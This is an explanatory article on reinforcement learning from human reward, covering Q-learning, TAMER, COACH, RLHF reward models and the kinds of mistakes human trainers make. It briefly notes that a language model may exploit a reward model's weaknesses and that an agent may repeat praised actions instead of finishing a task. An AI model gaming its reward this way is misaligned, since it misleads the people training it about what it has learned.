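# Reward from people in reinforcement learning: how human mistakes spread and how to limit them

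## Reinforcement learning when a person gives the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after it acts. Usually a fixed, programmed function computes this number, called environment reward, from what happens in the task, such as the score of a video game or the speed of a simulated robot. A person can supply the number instead. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) uses the term interactive shaping for an arrangement in which a person, the trainer, watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval with a key, a mouse or the voice. The agent receives each signal as a number with a time stamp, and this number is called human reward.

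Trainers make mistakes, and a learning algorithm treats a mistaken reward the same as a correct one unless its designer makes it do otherwise. The amount of harm depends largely on where the trainer's signal enters the learning process and whether the agent has another source of reward to check it against.

### Why researchers turn to people, and to which people

Some goals are easy to recognise but very hard to write as a reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to compute its reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the programmer wanted. They instead showed people pairs of short clips of the agent and asked which was better. With about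 an hour of such comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they saw no clear way to write a reward function. Language models raise the same difficulty. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody has a formula for following instructions in this way.

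The other reason is speed. An agent may wander for a long time before it meets any reward. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, cite the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that it ranks among the hardest games for exploration. A person who already knows the task can shorten the search. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, observed that agents which learn only from a trainer typically improve faster than agents which learn from environment reward, but level off at a lower level of performance, which suggests using both. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, had already let agents learn first from a trainer and then from environment reward. The better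 combinations beat either source alone, though only on a single small task in which a car has to climb a hill.

Most of this work assumes a non-expert trainer, which can mean someone who lacks knowledge of machine learning or of the task itself. For Knox and Stone, the trainer is a user who cannot program but often knows the task well. The contractors in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues may have known much less. They read a description of one or two sentences, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair, with no understanding of the algorithm. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. None of these roles requires training in machine learning, but the trainers' knowledge of the task ranges from thorough to slight. Errors can therefore come from trainers who know the task but signal clumsily,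 or from trainers who don't know it, whose feedback may be wrong even when it is perfectly consistent.

### States, actions and values

A corridor of five cells in a row can illustrate how reinforcement learning works. The agent starts in cell 1, and the goal is cell 5. The state is the agent's situation, which here is the number of the cell it is in. Each state has two actions, left and right, and moving left in cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. The environment reward is 10 for the step into cell 5 and 0 for every other step. An episode is one run from the start to the goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy here is to go right in every cell.

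What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent in cell 1 that walks straight to the goal receives the reward of 10 on the fourth step, so its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Under the best policy, Q(4, right) is 10. Q(4, left) is 8.1, because an agent that steps back to cell 3 still reaches the goal, two steps later. An agent that knew these values would pick the action with the larger one in each cell, but the margins are not wide. In cell 1, the values are 7.29 for right and 6.56 for left.

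The agent has to estimate these values from experience. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action, and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has just reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the table's highest estimate for that state. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The procedure in the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* starts with arbitrary estimates, except that the value of the final state is always 0.

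In this example, every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent walks straight to the right. Its first three steps change nothing, because the reward and all the estimates ahead are 0. The fourth step gives a reward of 10, so Q(4, right) = 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 5. In the second episode, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 still gives no reward, but Q(4, right) is now 5, so Q(3, right) = 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25. Later episodes update the estimates in the same way.

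| Estimate | After episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(1, right) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Q(2, right) | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 8.1 |
| Q(3, right) | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Q(4, right) | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |

The 10 points reach cell 2 only through the estimates for cells 4 and 3, moving one cell per episode, and a wrong number in the table would spread the same way. A real agent would also have to try the left steps to learn that they are worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a common rule in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

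In reinforcement learning, discounting gives a reward less weight the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes three steps after the present one counts for 73% of its value, whether a program or a person gives it. Discounting somebody's advice, in the everyday sense, means trusting it less, which is a separate operation. Halving every human reward because the trainer is often wrong reduces the influence of one source, regardless of when the reward comes, and "down-weighting" is a less confusing name for that. The two are easy to confuse because researchers who work with human reward tend to pick low discount factors. Knox and Stone found values from 0 to 0.99 in earlier systems, whereas designers who program the reward rarely go below 0.9. But a low discount factor only reduces the weight of later rewards, so a wrong reward for the step the agent has just taken still counts in full.

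### Where the person's signal can enter

Suppose the agent steps right in cell 3 and the trainer approves. The system's design determines what the approval changes, and there are five main possibilities.

The trainer's signal can be the only reward. A signal of +1, for example, then replaces r in the update, and the agent does not receive the 10 points at the goal. Zhang and colleagues describe a system of this kind, built by Pilarski and colleagues, in which the trainer gave +0.5 or −0.5 and silence counted as 0. The system learned useful policies from consistent trainers and worse ones from inconsistent trainers.

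The trainer's reward can also be combined with the environment reward. The simplest method, reward shaping, replaces the environment reward R(s, a) with R(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a), where Ĥ is the trainer's reward as predicted by TAMER, Knox and Stone's framework for learning from a trainer's signals, and β is its weight. Knox and Stone compared reward shaping with three other methods. Q augmentation adds the same term to the action values, both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates its table of values. Action biasing adds the term only when the agent chooses, and control sharing, with probability β, takes the action with the highest Ĥ. On two small tasks, driving a car up a hill and keeping a pole upright, action biasing and control sharing did best. Neither changes the update rule, so a trainer's mistake may lead the agent to choose the wrong action, but the table is still updated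 using only environment reward.

A third design treats the signal as a label on the action. In *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, if the trainer says "right" after the agent steps right in cell 3, the word is evidence that the step is the best action there, and it adds nothing to the reward. This avoids an arbitrary choice of how many points "right" is worth. When the same researchers tuned reward shaping for comparison, the best value was 100 in a small version of *Pac-Man* and 1 in a small version of *Frogger*. However, their trainer was simulated, with a fixed chance of being correct.

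Alternatively, the signal can become data for a reward model, a function that learns to predict the reward a person would give and then stands in for the person. The practical reason, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent. Modern agents may need thousands of hours of experience, more than any trainer could watch, and Christiano and colleagues trained theirs with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. The drawback is that a judgement about cell 3 also affects the predicted reward in places the trainer has never looked at.

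Finally, the trainer can give a demonstration by taking over and walking the corridor. The agent may copy the actions directly, or look for a reward function under which those actions would be best and then learn from that. Either way, the person has to be able to do the task, which rules out demonstrations for, say, a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

People can also give feedback in other ways, such as by setting intermediate goals or showing by their gaze what is important. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses nine dimensions to classify the forms found in the literature. A single system may well use more than one form of feedback.

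### A helper beside the environment reward, or the only source

In one setting, the trainer helps an agent that also receives a trustworthy environment reward. Knox and Stone state that the environment reward alone defines the best behaviour here, and the human signal is guidance. If the trainer mistakenly keeps approving of left steps in cell 3, the agent lingers in the middle of the corridor, but it can still earn the 10 points in cell 5, and further experience can override the bad guidance. This holds only if the human signal fades or stays out of the learned values, because a large enough bonus that is permanently part of the reward can change which behaviour earns the most.

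In the other setting, the trainer is the agent's only source of reward. Knox and Stone distinguish between the learning objective, which is what the agent maximises, and the task objective, which is what the trainer wants. An agent can do very well on the first and badly on the second. If the trainer consistently approves of left steps in cell 3, nothing in the agent's data contradicts that approval, so left is the correct move under the learning objective. Any remedy has to come from the human signals themselves or from assumptions about how people make mistakes. Metz and colleagues add that a true reward function may not exist when the judgement is a matter of taste.

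Experiments in which a person gives the reward often use tasks that already have a programmed reward, so much of the evidence comes from tasks that don't need human feedback. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, hid the programmed reward from the agents, and then used it to score the results. When they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that did need human feedback, they had no such score and could only judge the result by watching.

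Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known case in which people are the only source of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reports that the standard framework is now the version Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, which is OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions. Training starts with a model that has already learned to imitate demonstrations. People then compare different answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model r to their choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable. A reinforcement learning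 algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a high predicted reward, minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting version. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may exploit the reward model's weaknesses and get no better at what people want.

In the corridor's terms, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. Many RLHF methods treat each prompt as independent of the others, so a mistake can't spread from a later state back to an earlier one. It spreads instead through the reward model, which learns from answers people compared and then scores answers they never saw. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then used it in the final training stage on roughly 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

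## How a person's reward differs from environment reward

The Q-learning update assumes that the reward r applies to the step the agent has just taken, measures what that step is worth for the task, and comes from a function that stays the same throughout training, however well or badly the agent behaves. A programmer can give environment reward all of these properties. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, call environment reward "flawless by definition", because the reward function determines which behaviour counts as best. However, it carries little information, since most steps earn the same number. Almost every human reward signal separates behaviour the trainer likes from behaviour the trainer dislikes, but people get bored, set low standards and make mistakes.

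A person's reward differs from environment reward partly because trainers are careless. But even attentive trainers who know the task use reward in ways that break the assumptions behind r, and these ways are fairly regular.

### Delay

Environment reward arrives with the step that earned it. A person has to see the step, judge it and press a key, which takes about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*). This delay hardly matters in a slow task, but in the version of the hill-climbing car task used in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. By the time a signal arrives, the agent has usually taken several more steps, and an update that credits the latest step would reward the wrong one.

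The Markov assumption here is that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) point out in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that a late signal also depends on earlier ones.

Environment reward is often late in another sense. A checkers program that rewards only the result gives 0 for every move until the game ends, and the learner then has to pass credit back through the earlier moves, as with the 10 points in the corridor. A person who understands checkers can punish a bad move within a second, long before it leads to a lost piece. The trainer's signal is slightly late, but it can reflect consequences many moves away.

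### Positive bias

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, an early study of how untrained people give reward, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) used a computer game they had built, *Sophie's Kitchen*. The agent, a virtual robot called Sophie, learns to bake a cake through Q-learning. She has to put flour and eggs into a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. Eighteen participants trained Sophie for as long as they felt necessary. They could drag the mouse at any time to send a reward between −1 and +1, while the program gave −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. All but one taught Sophie the task.

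On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This is evidence against what Thomaz and colleagues first suspected, that Sophie was simply earning more praise as she improved.

This breaks the assumption that reward measures only progress on the task. Several participants said in interviews that they thought the agent would learn better from positive feedback, so some of the praise may have been encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues offer another explanation. A Q-learning agent does not visibly react to punishment, so people may conclude that it is ignoring them and stop punishing it. Their study could not separate the two explanations. They planned a new version in which Sophie undoes her last action after negative feedback, where possible,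 so that people could see an effect.

An update that adds a person's encouragement to the task reward overvalues whatever the agent was doing at the time. The agent may even learn to repeat a part of the task that earns praise instead of finishing the task.

### Guidance about future actions

In standard reinforcement learning, a reward is for something that has already happened. *Sophie's Kitchen* let people click on an object as they sent a reward, to show what the reward was about. The learning algorithm did not use the click, which only recorded what the participant had in mind.

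If participants had used these object rewards as feedback, they would have clicked on the object Sophie had just used. Eight of the 18 gave fewer than half of their object rewards to that object. Fifteen rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of her. Thomaz and colleagues argue that this can only be guidance, since an empty bowl on the shelf is not a desirable stage in baking a cake. The interviews largely support this explanation. Many participants said they were pointing out the object Sophie should use next, but others said they had not understood what object rewards meant for the agent, so some clicks may reflect confusion.

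Q-learning cannot use a reward as advice about the next action. Suppose Sophie, the agent, has just put the flour back on the shelf, and the trainer rewards the empty bowl to tell her to pick it up. The advice is good, but the update credits the reward to putting back the flour, which makes that action more likely in future.

Knox and colleagues suggest that people reward what they expect a learner to do as well as what it has done. Their example is a dog owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake. The owner doesn't mind the staring but wants to stop the dog from eating the cupcake. An agent that could learn from such signals might turn back before it walked off a cliff, whereas ordinary credit assignment would only apply the punishment to steps the agent had already taken. But Knox and colleagues saw no obvious rule for dividing the credit between past and future actions. Thomaz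 and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem by giving trainers a second mouse button for guidance.

### Change over time

Q-learning combines many rewards for the same state and action into one estimate. This makes sense only if the reward function is stationary, meaning it stays the same during training.

Participants gave 0.77 rewards per action on average. The ratio rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall as the novelty wore off, and by the third quarter many people were near or above one reward per action. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. This timing suits Q-learning poorly, because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones. Many participants also tried object rewards early on but gave them up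 after noticing that they had no special effect.

Other studies found that people give less positive feedback as training goes on. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), nine people trained an agent to play *Tetris*. They gave more reward per game until the third game and then much less, although the games stayed about the same length. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 37 people trained a virtual dog whose scripted movements improved over eight simulated days. Their praise for correct steps shrank from the third day on but remained positive.

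The reported rise and fall in reward may not conflict. Thomaz and colleagues report the rise only for the first three quarters of training, so their result doesn't rule out a fall at the end. A trainer can also reward more steps while giving less for each. A change in either frequency or size is a problem for Q-learning, because its estimates combine early and late rewards that the trainer gave by different standards.

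### Dependence on what the learner does

Trainers might praise the agent less because they are tired. They might also judge each step against what the agent usually does, and so stop rewarding a step once it is no longer an improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to test the second explanation.

In one study, participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without entering any green cells. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and saw examples of each behaviour. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider that ran from −50, for punishment, to +50,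 for praise and treats.

Each dog followed a script in which it walked the route twice in its usual manner, then took the detour on the third walk. All participants therefore judged the same first step from the same starting cell, and only the dog's history differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback for the first step of the detour | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
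| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 25 points. The bad condition differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue can't explain the result, because everyone trained for the same three short walks. A standard reward function R(s, a) can't represent this pattern, because it gives the step the same value whatever the agent did before.

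To judge improvement, a trainer needs a fairly accurate idea of what the learner currently does. In the eight-day experiment, Ho and colleagues asked people to rate the dog's ability after each day. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the dog's scripted skill. But the task was very simple, with at most six steps a day, and an agent's policy in a larger task would be harder to follow.

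### Reward as a comment on behaviour

These habits make more sense if people use reward to communicate. Before the eight-day experiment, Ho and colleagues had asked 39 people to judge single steps by 24 dogs, each learning to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. Only one participant gave rewards suited to a learner that maximises its total reward. Seventeen praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 judged each dog by the kind of place it was in, and praised it for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house.

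Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion in three further sets of experiments, reported in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. In one set, participants trained working learning algorithms instead of scripted dogs. People were strongly biased towards using rewards to signal which behaviour is correct, rather than as a quantity for the learner to collect.

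The designer of an agent has to decide what a person's reward signals mean. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, lists interpreting human feedback correctly as one of the main challenges of learning from it. The methods TAMER and COACH interpret feedback differently.

### TAMER: the signal as a long-term judgement

In a fast task, Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) has three steps, which the agent repeats as it acts.

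The algorithm first divides the credit for each signal among recent actions. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the trainer's delay, and each action receives credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it. For the car task, Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If every action lasts 0.15 seconds and a signal arrives just as one ends, that action gets no credit, because the trainer could not have reacted to it yet. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. In *Tetris*, the agent took less than one action per second, so trainers could respond to each action separately and the algorithm did not need this step.

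The agent then updates its reward model Ĥ(s, a). In its simplest form, the model describes the state and action by a list of numbers, or features, and multiplies each one by a weight. If the trainer gives a reward h, the update is:

error = h − predicted reward

weight ← weight + α × error × feature

In the car task, the feature in this formula is an average of the recent actions, weighted by their credit. The model's weights change slightly after every signal, so the model can adjust if the trainer's standards rise. The weights stay the same when the trainer gives no signal, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

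Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It needs no separate rule for exploration as long as the trainer knows what is wrong. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, the action's predicted reward falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries.

TAMER does not add up future rewards. Knox, Stone and Breazeal note in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that this amounts to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0. The justification is that the trainer has already thought about the future. A trainer approves of a step to the right in cell 1 of the corridor because the goal lies in that direction, so the agent doesn't have to trace the 10 points back from cell 5. Knox and Stone conclude that learning from a trainer is mostly supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples to predict labels, in this case the trainer's rewards.

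The drawback is that the trainer has to communicate the right action in every kind of situation. Knox and colleagues point out that a method that looks ahead would let people reward an outcome, such as reaching a goal, and leave the agent to work out the steps. If a trainer praises a TAMER agent only when it arrives in cell 5, the agent gets a useful label for the step from cell 4 but none for the earlier steps.

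Knox and Stone tested TAMER on *Tetris*, where the player stacks falling pieces to complete and clear horizontal lines. The agent used 22 features, including the height of each column and the number of holes, to choose where each piece should land. Five of the nine trainers had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had none in computer science. After two practice runs, the trainers taught their agents to clear an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. The other methods in the comparison learned from environment reward.

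| Method | Mean lines per game at its peak | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned much faster than the others, but its peak performance was far below that of the best. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game and said they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that the algorithm was partly responsible, because it makes small updates of a fixed size and its simple model may be unable to represent the trainer's judgement. They later reported, though only anecdotally, in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* that an improved version scored five to ten times as high.

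In the car task, 19 people trained agents. For the first five episodes, these agents did better on average than a standard algorithm tuned for performance over 20 episodes. The algorithm then caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

These results are good evidence that TAMER is a quick way to teach an agent. They are weaker evidence that human reward is a long-term judgement, because Knox and Stone compared TAMER with agents that learned from environment reward. A direct test would give the same human signals to an agent that adds up future rewards.

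### COACH: the signal as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, around the result of their dog experiment. They treat feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s under the agent's current policy, and V(s) is the average of the action values in state s, weighted by how often the agent takes each action there.

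In the dog example, suppose with invented numbers that walking through the green cells is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 9. The detour's advantage is then 6 − 2 = 4 for a dog that always walks through the green cells, 6 − 6 = 0 for one that always takes the detour, and 6 − 9 = −3 for one that always takes the shortest route. As the dog improves, the detour goes from earning praise to earning punishment, although its value for the task never changes. Praise for the best action also shrinks towards 0 as the agent adopts it, which matches the fading rewards in the eight-day experiment.

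If people had judged the step only against the dog's past behaviour, the alright dog would have received feedback of about 0 for repeating its usual detour. People gave it −18.3 on average, so they seem to have also compared the step with the route they wanted.

COACH belongs to the family of actor-critic algorithms. In these, one component, the actor, holds the policy, and another, the critic, calculates after each step whether things went better or worse than expected. That calculation is an estimate of the advantage, so MacGlashan and colleagues let the trainer replace the critic. The policy consists of a probability for each action, controlled by adjustable parameters θ. After feedback f, the update is:

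θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The term π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move the parameters to raise it. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by the probability keeps the update from favoring frequent actions merely because they receive feedback more often.

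If f equals the advantage, these updates on average move the policy in the direction that raises the expected return. The policy then converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. This guarantee requires the trainer to know the agent's policy, but a real trainer can only estimate it by watching the agent.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the algorithm credited each signal to the action six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds before, and gave progressively less credit to the actions before that one. The trainer could send −1, +1 or +4. For −1 and +1, the credit halved with about every half second further back in time. For +4, it took almost four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a long sequence of actions at once.

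The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. The trainer taught one of them with a method from animal training. He or she taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then rewarded the whole sequence with +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

### Where TAMER and COACH disagree

Zhang and colleagues express the difference in terms of action values. Under TAMER, the signal roughly corresponds to the value of the action under the policy the trainer has in mind, while under COACH it corresponds to the action's advantage over the agent's current policy. A trainer might give +1 for a right step in cell 3 of the corridor and less for the same step later.

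| Interpretation | Meaning of the +1 | Meaning of weaker praise later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | The step earned 1 point, which adds to any later rewards | The step now earns fewer points |
| TAMER | The step is a good choice, with its later effects included | The step is a worse choice than the model predicted |
| COACH | The step is better than the agent's usual behaviour in cell 3 | The agent already goes right most of the time |

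MacGlashan and colleagues made a TAMER agent unlearn a behaviour by praising it less over time. They first taught a TurtleBot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal. They then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. After the trainer rewarded this once, the robot moved forward.

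For example, suppose the model predicts 6 for staying and 4 for moving, and the trainer then gives staying a reward of 1. An update that goes halfway lowers the prediction for staying to 3.5. Moving now has the higher prediction, even though the trainer has only ever approved of staying. Under COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

TAMER also learned only three of the five behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons. But the trainer in these tests co-wrote the COACH paper and deliberately used fading praise, which TAMER is not designed to handle. The tests show that TAMER can fail with such a trainer, but they don't measure how often ordinary trainers would cause the same failure.

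People also differ from one another. Of the 39 participants who judged single steps, the 17 who praised the dog for being on the path would have approved equally of left and right steps in the corridor. With such a trainer, TAMER would predict the same reward for both steps, and COACH would push the policy equally in both directions, so its updates would cancel out on average. Neither method could learn that the goal is on the right.

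### Misinterpreted signals and mistaken signals

Even with a suitable interpretation of the person's reward, an algorithm can attach a correct judgement to the wrong event. Knox and colleagues had this problem when they used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled robot, in behaviours such as approaching an object and stopping in front of it. When Nexi switched to a new action, its movement took a moment to change visibly. A trainer could therefore reward the previous action, which was still on view, while the algorithm credited the new one. The researchers made turns last 2.5 seconds and other actions 1.5 seconds to give the trainer time to respond to the right action.

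Nearly all the failed training sessions with Nexi came from such mismatches between what the robot was doing or sensing and what the trainer believed. Most often, the tracking cameras lost the object and the trainer didn't notice, a problem that was dealt with by adding an audible alarm.

More careful judgement by the trainer would not have helped in these cases. The trainer who rewards an empty bowl may know exactly how to bake a cake, and the trainer who praises a familiar action more faintly may still want the agent to repeat it. A signal is the person's mistake only if it would still be wrong for the task after the algorithm had connected it with the right action and interpreted it as the trainer meant it.

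## What counts as a human error, and why it is hard to detect

A human error is a gap between the feedback a person gives and the feedback that would teach the agent the intended behaviour. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, uses a similar standard, under which feedback is correct if better actions receive higher values, so that it leads the agent to the best policy. The exact numbers can vary. If an agent picks the action with the higher predicted reward, as TAMER does, a trainer who gives +1 for right steps in the corridor and −1 for left steps teaches the same policy as one who gives +10 for right and +3 for left.

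The definition is easy to apply when a programmed reward defines the task, but harder when the trainer's signals are the only evidence of what the trainer wants.

### Slips, misconceptions, disagreements and missing opinions

A trainer who means to approve but presses the wrong key makes a random error. A harder case is a distracted trainer who presses keys without looking and happens to approve a correct step. This signal matches the correct one, so it isn't an error, although it carries no information about the task. One correct signal is therefore weak evidence that the trainer is reliable.

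A systematic error is a mistake that the trainer repeats in the same kind of situation. For example, some of Ho and colleagues' participants praised the virtual dog for following the path away from the house. This praise is a systematic error if the dog is supposed to reach the house, but it is correct if the participant only cares about keeping the dog out of the garden. An observer who has only the signals can't tell which is the case.

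Some systematic errors affect only certain states. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues give the example of a person who teaches a robot arm without understanding the limits of its joints. The teacher may encourage an efficient path that would take the arm into an unsafe or impossible position, but give correct feedback everywhere else. This feedback is an error even if the teacher really wants the arm to take the shortest path, because it doesn't teach the best behaviour the arm can perform, and the teacher would presumably change it after learning about the limits. An overall accuracy score doesn't reveal such errors, because a teacher who is always wrong in 5% of situations gets the same 95% as one who makes random mistakes 5% of the time.

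Honest disagreement is harder to classify. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether the judgements behind RLHF reflect real preferences. They describe annotators (people who label or rate answers) who understand "helpful" differently. One takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own standard perfectly. If the developer wants informative answers, the second annotator's labels contain errors, though a vague instruction may have caused them. If the developer wants to satisfy both kinds of user, neither annotator is wrong. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target as the central statistical problem. The target could be the average preference, a subgroup's preference, each individual's preference or some robust combination. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer answer A. The other four honest labels are errors if the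 target is the majority's preference, but not if it is each individual's.

Finally, people sometimes answer without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. If the greeting has one correct rating, at least two of these are wrong. But the annotator may have had no preference to compare the ratings with, in which case the error has no definite size.

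Inconsistent ratings can have other causes. Another annotator rated an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, one the person forms on the spot. The annotator may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other, and both views are reasonable. A third case looks like an ordinary mistake. An AI repeated the user's prompt, and the annotator rated this reply 47 one time and 1 another, probably because they read it carelessly when they gave it 47.

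### What more data does to each kind of error

Suppose the correct reward in cell 3 of the corridor is +1 for a right step and −1 for a left step, and the trainer flips each reward by accident with probability 0.2. The average reward for a right step is then

0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

and the average for a left step is −0.6. In general, flipping a reward with probability p multiplies its average by 1 − 2p. The rewards shrink to 60% of their true size, but right still ranks above left.

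If the trainer misunderstands cell 3 and is wrong there 80% of the time, right steps average −0.6 and left steps +0.6, so their order reverses. The table shows the chance that most of the trainer's signals about one step are wrong.

| Signals about the step | Trainer wrong 20% of the time | Trainer wrong 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

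After 25 signals, an agent will almost certainly draw the right conclusion from the careless trainer and the wrong one from the mistaken trainer. An agent that measured its confidence by the amount of data would be very sure of that wrong conclusion.

Error rates can also differ between actions. With rewards of +1 and −1, the order of the two actions' average rewards reverses only if their error rates add up to more than 1. Suppose a trainer should reward steps to the right and punish steps to the left, but is wrong about 60% of the former and 30% of the latter. The average rewards are then −0.2 for right and −0.4 for left. Right still ranks higher, although the trainer punishes both actions more often than they reward them. But the errors shrink the gap between the averages from 2 to 0.2, so the agent needs many more signals to detect it.

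When annotators honestly disagree, adding more of them gives a better estimate of how opinion is divided, but it doesn't settle whose opinion the agent should follow. When people have no opinion, collecting more answers may produce a stable average that represents nobody's preference.

### Why checking the answers is not enough

A developer can ask the same person again or ask someone else. The results differ for each kind of error.

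| Source of the problem | The same person judges again | Other people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Usually the correct answer | Usually the correct answer |
| Systematic error, in all states or only some | The same wrong answer | The correct answer, unless they share the misconception |
| Honest disagreement | The same answer | A lasting split |
| No real opinion | Scattered answers | Scattered answers |

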